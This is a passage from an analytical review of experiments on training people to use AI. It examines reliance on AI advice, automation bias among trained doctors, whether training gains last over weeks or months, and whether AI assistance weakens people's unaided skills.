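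He and colleagues take this to mean that the tutorial helps overconfident people and harms underconfident ones. But regression to the mean could produce much the same pattern without any tutorial. Suppose a woman gets four of six questions right on average and expects to get four. If she gets five right in the first round, she counts as underrating herself. In the next round she will probably get about four, so her accuracy falls and her self-assessment improves, even if she has learned nothing. The 87 participants came only from the tutorial groups, and the researchers had left out everyone whose first self-assessment was accurate, so some improvement in self-assessment was likely even without a tutorial.

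Comparing everyone who received the tutorial with everyone who did not avoids this problem. In the second round, the two groups did not differ significantly in accuracy or reliance. He and colleagues suggest that the benefit to some participants and the harm to others cancelled out, but a tutorial that had no effect on anyone would give the same result.

*To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) tested training that focused on the AI's errors. In two rounds of ten, 234 participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with help from an AI that was right about eight reviews in each round. Between the rounds, 177 participants practised "debugging" the AI on eight further reviews. They decided whether its verdict was right, corrected the words it had highlighted as evidence, and then learned what they had missed. The other 57 judged the same eight reviews without feedback.

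After debugging, participants' accuracy fell slightly, from 67% to 63%. When the AI's answer differed from theirs and was right, they switched to it 30% of the time, down from 38%. They were no better at resisting bad advice. When the AI's answer differed and was wrong, they switched 39% of the time, compared with 36% before. But each round contained only two wrong verdicts, so the figures for bad advice rest on at most two cases per person.

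He and colleagues attribute the fall in reliance to early exposure to the AI's weaknesses. However, the fall did not differ significantly between people who had debugged the AI and those who had not. Fatigue could also explain the fall, because the session took 51 minutes on average.

The choice of practice reviews may have worked against the training. The AI was wrong on half of the practice reviews but on only a fifth of those in the test. Participants already underestimated the AI, guessing after the first round that it had been right on about 6 reviews out of 10, and seeing so many errors in practice gave them no reason to raise that estimate. Those who saw the errors first had the largest drop in how often they followed correct advice, from 43% to 29%, although the order of the practice reviews made no significant difference overall.

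A practice set of eight reviews with the AI's real error rate would contain one or two errors, which gives learners little to practise on. Adding errors provides more practice but makes the AI look less accurate than it is. A trainer could tell learners the real error rate and that the set contains extra errors, but this experiment did not test that.

### Trials in which everyone had training

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues ran three trials of trained doctors, including the Pakistani trial that compared such doctors with and without an LLM. None of the three included untrained doctors, so they show how trained doctors behave in different conditions but don't measure the effect of the training.

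| Trial | Doctors | AI | What the researchers randomised | Diagnostic reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 58 | GPT-4o | AI or no AI | 71.4% with the AI, 42.6% without |
| Seeded errors | 44 | GPT-4o | Errors in 3 of 6 cases, or no errors | 73.3% with errors, 84.9% without |
| Nudge | 72 | ChatGPT-5.1 | Accuracy cues or no cues, with errors in 3 of 6 cases for everyone | 7.6 points higher with cues |

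In the access trial, the AI working alone scored higher overall than the doctors who used it. According to LUMS, the university in Lahore where Qazi works, the doctors had 20 hours of training and did better than the AI in 31% of cases, which involved warning signs and contextual details that the AI seems to have missed.

*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes an earlier trial, from 2024, that did not require AI training. Its 50 physicians scored a median of 76% with an LLM and 74% without one, a gain of 2 points, against almost 29 in Pakistan. Doctors with AI scored about the same in both trials. The gain was larger in Pakistan because doctors without AI scored much lower there (43% against 74%). Training in AI use can't explain those lower scores. The trials also differed in their participants and in the time they allowed.

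*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested whether trained doctors could resist errors deliberately inserted into ChatGPT's recommendations. The doctors had 75 minutes for six written cases and could choose whether to look at the recommendations. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. After statistical adjustment, doctors offered recommendations with errors scored 14.0 points lower than those offered recommendations without them (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). Only half the cases contained errors, so if scores on the other half were unchanged, the average loss was about 28 points on each case with an error.

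The abstract attributes this loss to automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system uncritically. Some of the loss may instead come from lacking the help that correct recommendations provide. A doctor who ignored a wrong recommendation could still score lower than a colleague who received good advice. A third group working without any AI would have shown how much of the 14-point loss came from following errors. The result does suggest that doctors are still some way short of catching every error after 20 hours of training.

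*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) reports an attempt to reduce the problem. According to its entry on DecenTrialz, a website that lists clinical trials, the trial required at least 10 hours of training with ChatGPT or a similar model, including practice in writing prompts and evaluating answers. One group then saw ChatGPT's recommendations with a general note on its accuracy on a standard benchmark and, for each case, an estimate of the recommendation's accuracy, shown as a number and a traffic light. Each estimate was the average of ratings from three LLMs of different families.

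Doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher than those who did not (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The cues were a warning in the interface rather than further training, and they gave information about each case that no earlier course could have included. We can't tell from the average score whether they helped doctors tell good recommendations from bad ones or made doctors more sceptical of every recommendation, which could also raise scores in a test where half the recommendations were wrong.

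### AI literacy and self-judgement

Some studies compare how much people already know about AI with how they use it. Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None the Wiser*, found that users with higher AI literacy judged their own results less accurately. This might suggest that training makes people overconfident.

However, the researchers observed differences in AI literacy rather than creating them. People who like technology may both read about AI and expect to do well with it. Someone who has often succeeded with a chatbot may learn more about AI and think more highly of her own answers without ever taking a course. Asking people to rate their own AI knowledge can also create a link, because those who overrate themselves will tend to do so both on the questionnaire and when they judge their results.

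Other correlations are more favourable. Puppart and Aru cite a study by Jacobs and colleagues (2021) in which clinicians who were not at all familiar with machine learning were seven times more likely to choose the treatment an AI recommended than those who were extremely familiar with it. They also cite Horowitz and Kahn (2023), who found that people with more background knowledge of AI showed less over-reliance and less under-reliance. Clerc and colleagues found almost no relation (r = 0.01) between pupils' answers to a questionnaire about generative AI and their scores on the science problems. These studies measured different outcomes, so they don't contradict one another. They share a weakness as evidence about training, because the people in them differed in much more than their knowledge of AI.

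Only randomised training can show whether a course changes how people judge their own work, and the Estonian study offers a little evidence. Pupils who had read the full text rated their confidence in their answers at 3.58 out of 5, not significantly different from 3.67 in the comparison group. A longer course that gave people repeated success with an AI might still inflate their confidence.

### What might separate better judgement from blanket scepticism

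A course that only makes people more sceptical lowers their accuracy when the AI is better than they are, so it matters which features of a course teach them to tell right output from wrong. The length of training is the easiest feature to compare, but it explains little so far. Texts of four and five minutes had opposite effects on under-reliance. The two-hour workshop had better results than the Estonian text, but it also differed in its pupils, tasks and use of live practice. The longest courses, given to the Pakistani doctors, had no comparison group.

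Practice may matter more if it resembles what people will do later. Workshop pupils practised predicting whether a prompt would work, judging the answer and trying again, and these were the behaviours that changed. The Estonian pupils read about mistakes but did not practise finding any. But people in the debugging experiment practised the same kind of review they were tested on, with feedback after each one, and still did not improve.

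One possible reason is that learners need a sign of error that they can see for themselves. A pupil can notice that a prompt leaves out a number from the problem. But a hotel review may contain little that shows whether its writer stayed at the hotel, so someone who knows that the AI makes mistakes still can't tell when it has made one, and can only trust it less in general. The 2021 warning about unfamiliar data and the traffic lights in the nudge trial both showed people which cases needed care, and both had some success. No experiment here has tested this explanation directly. It is also incomplete, because people have to look for the signs as well as know them. In the Estonian study, half the pupils accepted a weight of −200 grams, which is a visible sign of error.

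The mix of right and wrong examples could also affect whether people become better judges or just more sceptical. Puppart and Aru recommend that future training present an LLM's strengths as well as its weaknesses, and describe the tasks on which it is reliable. The debugging exercise did show as many right verdicts as wrong ones, but that split doesn't reflect the accuracy of an AI that is right four times out of five.

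Most of these experiments were too small to settle such questions. A rough rule gives the number of people needed in each group for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result:

n = 16 / d²

Detecting an effect of d = 0.5 takes about 64 people per group, and detecting an effect of 0.25, the size of the fall in over-reliance in Estonia, takes about 256. The same rule also gives the smallest effect that each experiment had a good chance of detecting with the number of people it had, if each person contributes one score and the groups differ only in their training.

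| Experiment | Training | People in each group | Smallest effect likely to be detected (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puppart and Aru | Text, about 4 minutes | 19 and 17 | 0.9 |
| Koyuturk and colleagues | Videos on sycophancy or general prompting | 32 and 28 (both trained) | 0.7 |
| Clerc and colleagues | Two-hour workshop | 76 and 40 | 0.6 |
| He and colleagues, debugging | Eight reviews with feedback | 177 and 57 | 0.4 |
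| He and colleagues, tutorial | Four questions with feedback | 124 and 125 | 0.4 |

The figure for the workshop is optimistic because pupils in the same class resemble one another. The two experiments by He and colleagues used stricter significance thresholds, so they needed somewhat larger effects than the table shows. Even so, their results make a large benefit from such brief feedback unlikely on those tasks. A small benefit remains possible in all five experiments.

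An improvement in people's ability to tell right output from wrong is harder to detect than a change in how often they accept output, because researchers have to measure responses to both kinds, each with some error. In the Estonian study, the standard deviation across pupils was 24 points for under-reliance and 29 for over-reliance. If the two are unrelated, the gap between a pupil's acceptance of right and wrong answers has a standard deviation of about 38 points. Training that widened this gap by 10 points would have an effect size of only d = 0.27, which would take about 225 pupils in each group to detect reliably. Much of the variation comes from testing each pupil on only four right and four wrong answers, so a study with a longer test could use fewer pupils.

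## What it means for a training gain to last

A training gain lasts if trained people still do better than similar untrained people some time after the course. Its size is the difference between the two groups at a stated delay:

lasting gain = trained group's average at that delay − comparison group's average at the same delay

Suppose employees who just finished a course on working with AI score 70 on average, while a comparison group scores 60. Six months later, the trained group scores 66 and the comparison group 64. The trained group's lead has fallen from 10 points to 2. Half of that drop is because the trained employees forgot some of what they learned, and half is because the untrained employees picked up some of the same skills by using AI.

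Comparing trained people only with their own earlier scores can give a very different answer. If the trained employees scored 60 before the course, they are still 6 points better than when they started, but their untrained colleagues gained 4 points in the same time. If both groups had scored 70 after six months, the course would no longer make a difference, even though the trained employees would have forgotten nothing.

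A gain that fades may still be useful. If trained employees' lead over untrained ones shrinks steadily from 10 points to 2 over six months, they are ahead by 6 points on average. That may satisfy an employer who wants staff to get used to a new tool sooner, but a hospital that trains its doctors once and depends on them for years needs to know how large the lead is at the end.

### Three ways the lead can shrink

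Trained people can forget, untrained people can catch up, and the AI can change so that the lesson no longer applies.

Untrained people are likely to catch up with trained ones wherever AI tools are easy to get. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) describes a six-month trial with over 7,000 workers at large firms, some of whom received Microsoft's AI assistant Copilot. Workers in both groups may also have used other AI tools such as ChatGPT, so the comparison group was not necessarily working without AI. A trial of training would have the same problem.

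People who use AI for weeks don't automatically learn to judge information better. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), participants judged true and false information with and without a chatbot over four weeks. They were about 21 percentage points more accurate with the chatbot's help than before it, but their independent judgement showed no lasting improvement. Untrained people may therefore catch up with trained people on some skills, such as wording a request, but not on others, such as noticing a false claim.

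A change in the AI can narrow the gap between trained and untrained people even if nobody has forgotten or learned anything. Suppose a course teaches people to recheck an AI's arithmetic. The old model makes 10 arithmetic errors in 100 reports. Trained people catch 8 of them and untrained people catch 3, so the course prevents 5 errors. A new model makes only one arithmetic error in 100 reports. If both groups catch the same share of errors as before, the course now prevents one error in 200 reports.

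What people learn about one AI system may not apply to another, as research on fake faces shows. In *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) trained 524 online participants to recognise AI-generated portraits. Misshapen teeth appeared in portraits from three older generators but in none of those the researchers sampled from two newer ones, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and GPT-5, so learning to inspect teeth would not have helped anyone recognise the newer portraits. An overly perfect look was common in portraits from the two newer generators and absent from the older ones.

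Each participant saw fakes from one of five generators and received either general training on all five or specific training on that one. With Stable Diffusion 3.5, specific training raised accuracy on single images from 89.4% to 97.4%, while general training lowered it from 88.0% to 81.2%. Both groups saw the same images, so a harder second test can't explain why only the general training group got worse. General training may have led people to look for flaws that these portraits didn't have. The study compared five fixed generators and didn't follow one as it changed, but training on an old model could mislead users of a new one in the same way.

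Measuring the lead is easier than explaining why it shrank. In the example of the employees, suppose the six-month test was 4 points easier than the first. The comparison group's rise from 60 to 64 would then reflect easier questions, and the trained group would have lost 8 points of skill instead of 4. The lead would still fall from 10 to 2, because an easier test helps both groups equally, but the whole fall would come from forgetting. Separating forgetting from catching up therefore requires tests of equal difficulty and the same version of the AI model each time.

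### Practice, retention and transfer

A learner can do well during a course without learning anything that lasts. Educational psychologists therefore distinguish performance during practice from learning, which shows only later, a distinction associated with a 2015 review by Soderstrom and Bjork. For example, a trainee who has just read that a chatbot invents references will probably check the reference in the next exercise. She may do so only because the warning is fresh, so her score can't show whether she will check one in a month.

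Two measures of the same training can give different results even without a long delay. In Bogart and colleagues' Navy course, trainees made clear gains on the quizzes at the end of each unit but showed no significant improvement on separate tests of AI literacy. The quizzes covered what trainees had just studied, so scores could have improved without a broader gain. But with only 13 trainees in the first of two cohorts, the separate tests could easily have missed a real improvement.

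Retention also differs from transfer. Suppose lawyers learn to check the court cases that an AI cites. If they can still do this after three months, they have retained the skill. If they also check an AI's summary of a contract more carefully, the skill has transferred to a new task. A low score on contract summaries after three months could mean that the lawyers forgot the lesson or that they never applied it to contracts. Testing both tasks on the day of the course and again later would show which, because lawyers who never applied the lesson to contracts would already score low on that task on the first day.

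### When the comparison group moves

Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2026), in *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind*, make the comparison group and the delay part of the definition of an effect. They study what people carry forward after using AI, including their skill, judgement, reliance and biases, and they call this the residual human state. In their notation, Γ (gamma) is a person's history of interaction with AI, Γᶜ is the alternative history used for comparison, and τ (tau) is the time since the interaction ended. The lasting effect is:

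effect at τ = X(Γ, τ) − X(Γᶜ, τ)

X is whichever part of the state the researchers measure. No one can live through both histories, so a study compares the averages of two groups.

The definition also applies to training, where Γ includes a course. The alternative can be no course, a leaflet or a different course, and each gives a different effect. A workshop might have a large lasting effect compared with no training but none compared with a one-page leaflet. A claim that "the gain lasted" is therefore incomplete without the length of time and the alternative used for comparison.

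Someone who takes a course before using AI for six months may end up with different habits from someone who takes it afterwards. The framework treats this effect of order as one form of path dependence. If an employer offers the comparison group the course at the end of a trial, those late learners may not respond as the first group did.

The change in the effect between two times is the change in one group minus the change in the other. For the employees, this is (66 − 70) − (64 − 60) = −8. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematics is ordinary causal inference, but they show what can be learned from it by reanalysing an experiment with a two-month follow-up.

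That experiment, reported in Corbett and Tangen's *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025), tested the use of AI to correct false beliefs, not training in AI use. The 375 participants rated 16 false statements about psychology, such as the claim that people use only 10% of their brains, from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers then randomly assigned them to three groups. One group discussed their most strongly held false belief with an AI that argued against it, another read a textbook-style passage on the subject, and the third chatted with an AI about something unrelated, such as whether they preferred dogs or cats. All three groups rated the statements again immediately afterwards, after 10 days and after two months.

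| Activity | Before | Just after | 10 days | 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI argues against the belief | 91 | 52 | 50 | 57 |
| Textbook-style passage | 93 | 62 | 64 | 66 |
| Unrelated AI chat | 89 | 85 | 78 | 75 |

These are average ratings of the targeted belief among people who answered every time. The corrective dialogue still had a clear effect after two months, but its advantage over the unrelated chat had shrunk, largely because belief also fell by 10 points after the unrelated chat (last row), although nobody had tried to correct it.

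Using all 375 participants, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues estimated that the corrective dialogue's lead over the unrelated chat fell by 15.8 points, from 36.6 to 20.8. Belief rebounded by 6.0 points in the dialogue group and fell by 9.8 in the chat group. By this count, 62% of the drop in the lead came from the chat group. That share depends on how the people who dropped out would have answered, and under other assumptions it ranges from 39% to 64%.

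Belief in the comparison group may have fallen partly through regression to the mean, because the researchers had picked each person's most extreme rating. Participants may also have thought about the statements after seeing them several times. Either influence could have lowered belief in the dialogue group too. If so, its 6-point rebound understates how much of the correction wore off, and the true loss could be as high as 15.8 points. The split alone therefore doesn't show how much people forgot.

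The choice of comparison also changes the conclusion. Corbett and Tangen concluded that the dialogue and the textbook passage had converged by two months because the difference between them was no longer statistically significant. In the reanalysis, the dialogue led the passage by 9.8 points at first and by 8.2 after two months. The lead narrowed by an estimated 1.6 points, with a 95% interval from a narrowing of 8.2 to a widening of 5.1, so the data neither demonstrate convergence nor rule it out.

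The corrections did not spread to other false beliefs. Ratings of the 15 statements that participants had not discussed did not differ significantly between the groups at any point. If lessons about AI work the same way, a user who learns that chatbots invent references may still trust their arithmetic. Teaching a general method of checking might carry over more easily, but a study would need to test that on errors the course had not mentioned.

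### Trials of AI-use training with a delayed test

Few trials of AI-use training have tested people again after weeks or months. *Bridging GenAI policy and practice* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest example, a trial that taught first-year programming students at the University of Toronto Mississauga to write prompts that make a chatbot act as a tutor instead of giving the answer. Each prompt has six parts, including the AI's role, the student's level, what the student finds difficult and what the AI should not reveal.

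The researchers randomly assigned students to one of four kinds of teaching. One group read a two-sentence reminder to use AI as a tutor. Another read worked examples in comic form. A third chose each part of a prompt from three options, and the fourth chose each part and then wrote it in their own words, with automated feedback. The scores below are percentages of the maximum for the 431 students who completed every stage. The last two columns give each group's lead over the reminder group.

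| Teaching | Minutes (median) | Before | Just after | Six weeks later | Lead just after | Lead six weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | 0.9 | 24 | 32 | 31 | n/a | n/a |
| Worked examples | 3.1 | 24 | 64 | 39 | 32 | 8 |
| Choosing parts | 11.1 | 24 | 69 | 40 | 37 | 9 |
| Choosing and writing | 36.9 | 23 | 74 | 47 | 42 | 16 |

Students who chose and wrote their prompts kept 16 points of their 42-point lead over those who had read the reminder, or a little under 40%. The 95% interval for the remaining lead, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, is about 11 to 21 points, so the advantage was real, and it was still large by the usual standards (d is about 0.9). The other two taught groups kept about a quarter of their lead. The leads shrank almost entirely because the taught groups' scores fell, since the scores of those who had read the reminder hardly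 changed.

Some of that fall may be due to differences between the tests. Students took the first two at home, where they had access to chatbots, and each had three questions on recent course topics. They took the last one on paper, without AI, as part of the final exam. It had one question, on databases, which the course had not covered. A lower score could reflect forgetting, difficulty transferring the skill to an unfamiliar topic, or tiredness at the end of an exam.

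Xiao and colleagues conclude that even the two-sentence reminder had a durable effect, because students who read it scored 6 points higher on the final test than on the first (the rounded scores in the table make this look like 7). But students took the first test in week 1 and read the reminder in week 8, so they had seven weeks of programming lessons, and probably of chatbot use, before reading it, and another five or six before the final test. Because every group received some teaching about AI, nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the reminder. The low starting score of 24% does suggest that everyday chatbot use had not taught students much about this way of prompting.

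Parts of the skill faded at different speeds. Just after reading the worked examples, students had gained 48 points on stating the AI's role, but six weeks later only 5 of those points remained. Students in every group were by then still better than at the start at stating their level and asking for a particular way of teaching. A single average would have hidden these differences. A refresher could focus on the parts people lose.

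The test also measured whether students could write such a prompt when an examiner asked, not whether they did so when a deadline was near. Students in all four groups reported prompting AI for learning more than once a week or nearly that often, and those taught the most did not report doing it more often than those who had read the reminder. Final exam scores ranged from 67% to 71% and did not differ significantly.

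*Enhancing pediatric asthma management in underdeveloped regions through ChatGPT training for doctors* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that followed Chinese doctors for two weeks but did not retest their skill. The researchers gave 94 doctors a five-minute lesson on ChatGPT and 92 others a lesson on searching the medical literature. The first group then answered questions about asthma with ChatGPT and scored 72 out of 100, while the second group used ordinary internet searches and scored 50. This difference reflects both the lesson and access to ChatGPT.

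Two weeks later, 62% of the doctors who had learned about ChatGPT were using it, against 4.3% of the others. These figures measure how many doctors used the tool, not how well they used it, although Zhang and colleagues describe the result as long-term effectiveness. Paperwork was among the most common uses, so many doctors were not practising the task the researchers had tested. The low figure in the other group also shows that those doctors were slow to catch up in early 2024, when few doctors in the study had tried ChatGPT.

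Neither trial tested whether people could still tell right AI output from wrong. The workshop study by Clerc and colleagues, with its two-day delay, is still the closest thing to a delayed test of that ability. Clerc and colleagues call for studies of repeated practice and transfer to new tasks. There appears to be no trial that plants errors in AI output and tests trained and untrained people both on the day of training and months later.

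The same gap exists in training for teachers. *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior* (2026) points out that existing measures don't follow teachers into practice, so there is little evidence of what they do with AI after a course. It draws on Playlab, a platform where teachers build chatbots for their pupils and colleagues. Playlab stores each chatbot's instructions and a transcript of every conversation. Such records could show, without a formal test, whether teachers keep using what they learned, but researchers would still need a comparison group.

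### What other kinds of training suggest

Studies of training in related skills give better evidence on whether gains last. Five months after the experiment on fake faces, 342 of the 524 participants came back, and Guo, Jia and colleagues found no significant decline in their accuracy. Participants repeated the earlier test, then judged 20 new images from the same generator so that the researchers could check whether they had learned general signs of a fake or only remembered particular pictures.

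This is encouraging, since noticing a flaw in a portrait resembles noticing one in an AI's answer. But all the participants had received some training, so their progress over the five months couldn't be compared with that of an untrained group. The people who returned may also have been the most interested. And they knew that many of the images were fake, whereas someone reading an AI's report at work has to suspect an error before looking for one. The result suggests that people can remember visual signs of fakery for months, if they are asked to look for them and the generator stays the same.

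Training against online deception comes closer to that situation. *Employee risk recognition and reporting of malicious elicitations* compared training in specific skills with ordinary awareness training among 72 employees at MITRE, an American non-profit that runs government research centres. The researchers tracked for 12 months whether employees reported malicious networking messages. They also tracked reports of harmless messages, because a course might simply make people report everything. A long study of AI-use training needs the same two measures.

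Knowledge and attitudes can fade at different speeds. In *Evaluation of an online training course for educational professionals on depression*, a two-hour course increased knowledge about depression and reduced stigma. Four weeks later, part of the knowledge gain remained, but stigma had returned to its original level. The study was small and did not involve AI, but it shows why a questionnaire about AI's weaknesses would be a poor substitute for a delayed test of reliance. People might remember that chatbots make mistakes long after they have stopped feeling wary of them.

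Even a good follow-up can leave it unclear how much of a gain lasted. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports a 400-person experiment on whether talking with an AI could make people readier to accept that they might be wrong. The difference between the treated and comparison groups was 0.187 points on the study's scale both immediately afterwards and 14 days later. The 95% interval for the change in that difference runs from a loss of 0.091 to a gain of 0.092, so the data are compatible with no loss, but also with the loss of almost half the effect. Most experiments on AI-use training have been much smaller, which would make it harder to tell a lasting gain from a fading one.

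Repeated practice may slow the decline. In *Do Gains from Generative AI-Enabled Adaptive Pretesting Persist?*, Akgun and Toker (2026) gave undergraduates an AI-assisted exercise before a lesson, then randomly assigned them to different kinds of follow-up. Students who had to recall the material at intervals did better on the final test than those who directed their own study with AI. The groups also put different amounts of effort into practice, so the benefit may come from practising more as well as from the spacing.

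For AI-use training, the equivalent would be a few short sessions over the following months in which people look for errors in new AI output. Recalling facts is simpler than deciding whether to trust an answer, so the benefit may not carry over in full. Unlike ordinary revision, these sessions would also let a trainer update the examples each time the model changed. Repeating old examples could do harm if the model no longer makes those errors.

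### When checking becomes a reflex

People can remember a checking routine, carry it out every day and still stop catching errors. This is a risk of habituation, the weakening of a response with repetition. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (De Jong, 2026) discusses this risk for interface prompts that ask users to think before they accept an AI's advice. Such prompts have reduced over-reliance in single sessions, but users who see the same prompt many times may learn to respond to it without thinking, much as people dismiss a familiar security warning.

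De Jong raises this as an open question and offers no new data on it. The argument seems likely to apply also to habits learned in a course. Suppose a trained employee opens the source behind each of the 20 AI answers she reads in a day. If one answer in 20 is wrong, she can find about one error a day. If the AI improves to one wrong answer in 200, she can find about one every two working weeks. Checking would take the same effort but turn up errors much less often, so it would be natural for her to start glancing at sources instead of reading them.

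Work pressure adds to the problem. De Jong notes that many organisations adopt AI to get more done, and that people with productivity targets have little time for deliberate reflection. De Jong also describes an earlier experiment with a feature that made people reason for themselves. They engaged with it when they felt able to solve the problem, and otherwise relied on the AI. If trained users behave the same way, they will stop checking first on hard questions, where they are least able to notice an error by chance.

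Counting checks would miss this kind of decline. Suppose that just after a course the employee opens 18 of 20 sources and catches 6 of 10 deliberately planted errors. Six months later she still opens 18 of 20 sources but catches only 3 of 10 errors. Her computer's records would show no change in the habit, although its benefit, measured by errors caught, has halved.

Researchers could test whether she has forgotten how to check or has stopped paying attention by giving her similar material and telling her that it contains mistakes. If she again finds 6 in 10, she has kept the skill, and another lesson would probably do little for her. She might benefit more from varied checks, or from checking fewer answers more thoroughly. If she still finds only 3, she needs to learn the skill again. An employee who reads fewer sources after the AI has become more accurate may also be using her time sensibly,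 but to judge that, researchers would need to know how accurate the AI was on the material she left unchecked.

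## What happens to ability when the AI is taken away

Catching an AI's errors takes skill in the task as well as a habit of checking. Suppose an accountant takes a course on checking AI-written tax calculations and then catches 6 of 10 planted errors. A year later she catches only 4 of 10. She may have forgotten the course, or she may have done so few calculations herself that she no longer recognizes wrong figures. Repeating the course would help only if she has forgotten it. Testing her on similar calculations without the AI would show whether her own skill has changed.

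The accountant's skill also affects how useful her scepticism is, since rejecting more advice of every kind helps only people who are more accurate than the AI. If her unaided accuracy falls during the year, the same scepticism will help her less, even if the AI and how she uses it stay the same.

### A missing tool or a lost ability

People usually do worse without a useful tool. A driver who follows satellite navigation every day will struggle to cross an unfamiliar city without it, but so might a driver who has never used it. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues therefore warn that a drop in performance after an AI is taken away is not by itself evidence that using it damaged anyone's competence. To show damage, researchers have to test people before they start using the AI and again without it afterward, and compare them with similar people who took the same tests but did the work without AI.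 The scores below are invented.

| Group | Alone, before | During practice | Alone, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practised with the AI | 60 | 85 | 60 |
| Practised without it | 60 | 64 | 68 |

The AI users' scores fall by 25 points when the AI is taken away, but they have lost no ability, because they do as well alone as they did at the start. They are still 8 points behind the other group because they missed the practice. If they had scored 54 at the end, they would have lost 6 points of ability and would be 14 points behind. A researcher needs the scores in the first column to tell whether people lost a skill or never gained it.

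The timing of the last test matters too. Someone who loses the AI a minute before the test may be annoyed, tired or still expecting help, and these effects can pass by the next day. Another unaided test days or weeks later would show whether the difference lasts.

### When AI replaces practice

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in the United States. Participants practised solving problems for about 10 to 15 minutes, some alone and some with the chatbot GPT-5 beside the problems. The researchers had given GPT-5 the solutions, so participants could get an answer just by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and gave everyone three more problems to solve alone, any of which they could skip.

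| Task | People analysed | Solved alone, AI group | Solved alone, comparison group | Skipped, AI group | Skipped, comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

All of these differences are statistically significant except the one in skipping in the second experiment. However, the first experiment probably exaggerated the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems, but people with the chatbot could solve that many by copying its answers. After all exclusions, the comparison group had lost 43 of its 163 members and the AI group only 6 of 191, so the comparison group had probably lost more of its weakest members. In the second experiment, exclusions were based on a short test before the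 practice, and the gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6 (d = 0.20).

The AI users are unlikely to have forgotten how to add fractions in a quarter of an hour. They may have learned less than the comparison group, which had just worked through 11 or 12 fraction problems, since both groups saw the correct solution whenever they submitted a wrong answer. They may also have tried less hard. Participants' pay did not depend on their answers, and someone who has just been given a series of answers may see little reason to work out the next three.

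Liu and colleagues treat this loss of persistence as a separate finding. They suggest that instant help changes people's sense of how long a task should take, which makes unaided work feel harder. In the last two experiments, they tried to rule out the sudden change of screen as a cause by giving the comparison groups a sidebar of worked solutions or test tips and then removing it. It is unclear whether people would give up as easily if the result mattered to them, or whether the effect would last until the next day.

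A larger trial in a school supports the same conclusion, but the evidence of harm is weaker than it first seemed. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) studied maths lessons at a Turkish high school. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, nearly 1,000 pupils took part over four 90-minute sessions. Some classes practised with an unrestricted chatbot, some with a version that gave hints but withheld answers, and some without AI. Minutes later, all of them took an exam on similar problems without AI.

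KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that pupils with an unrestricted chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than those without AI but scored 17% lower on the exam. Pupils with a version that gave hints solved 127% more problems and did about as well on the exam as those without AI. The pupils were still learning these topics, so any harm would be a skill they failed to gain rather than one they lost.

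Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalysed Bastani and colleagues' data and estimated that, after adjusting for teachers, the unrestricted chatbot lowered exam scores by 5.4 points out of 100. Bastani and colleagues had assigned whole classrooms, and the reanalysis included only 44 of them. With methods suited to so few classrooms, the 95% interval runs from a fall of 12.4 points to a rise of 1.5. Six of the 13 classrooms with the unrestricted chatbot had teachers who taught no class in another group, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the chatbot from that of the teacher. Without the adjustment for teachers, the estimated fall is 2.0 points.

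The reanalysis makes the harm from unrestricted help less certain, but a loss remains the best estimate. Liu and colleagues randomised individuals and also found lower scores, so a modest drop in performance in the minutes after use seems likely. The reanalysis does not change the gains during practice. The hint-giving chatbot raised practice scores by 36 points, but the interval for its effect on the exam runs from a fall of 4.2 points to a rise of 3.3, so hardly any of that gain carried over. Pupils may not notice this. According to Knowledge at Wharton, those who used AI overestimated how much they had learned, so asking people whether their skills have suffered cannot replace testing them.

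AI can also improve what people later do alone. In *Learning not cheating* (Lira, Rogers and colleagues, 2025), people who practised writing cover letters with an AI tool later wrote better letters without it than people who had practised alone. They also did better than people who had other help, either from searching for examples on Google or from human editors' feedback. People asked to forecast the result had expected practice with the AI to impair learning.

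People who only looked at a letter that the AI had revised learned as much as those who practised with the tool, so the benefit may have come from seeing a good example. Most of what makes a letter good is visible in the finished text, and a reader can imitate its structure and tone next time. But the answer to a fraction problem doesn't show how to reach it, so a pupil would also have to study the steps. Asking an AI to do the task may therefore teach people more about writing letters than about solving maths problems.

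### Weeks and months of use

Short experiments cannot show whether small effects add up. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, the four-week study in which a chatbot helped people judge news items, measured the unaided accuracy of 67 participants before and after they used the chatbot in each of three sessions. Their accuracy on new items just after using it was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0. Their accuracy at the start of each session fell by 6.8 points over the same period, with a 95% interval from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7.

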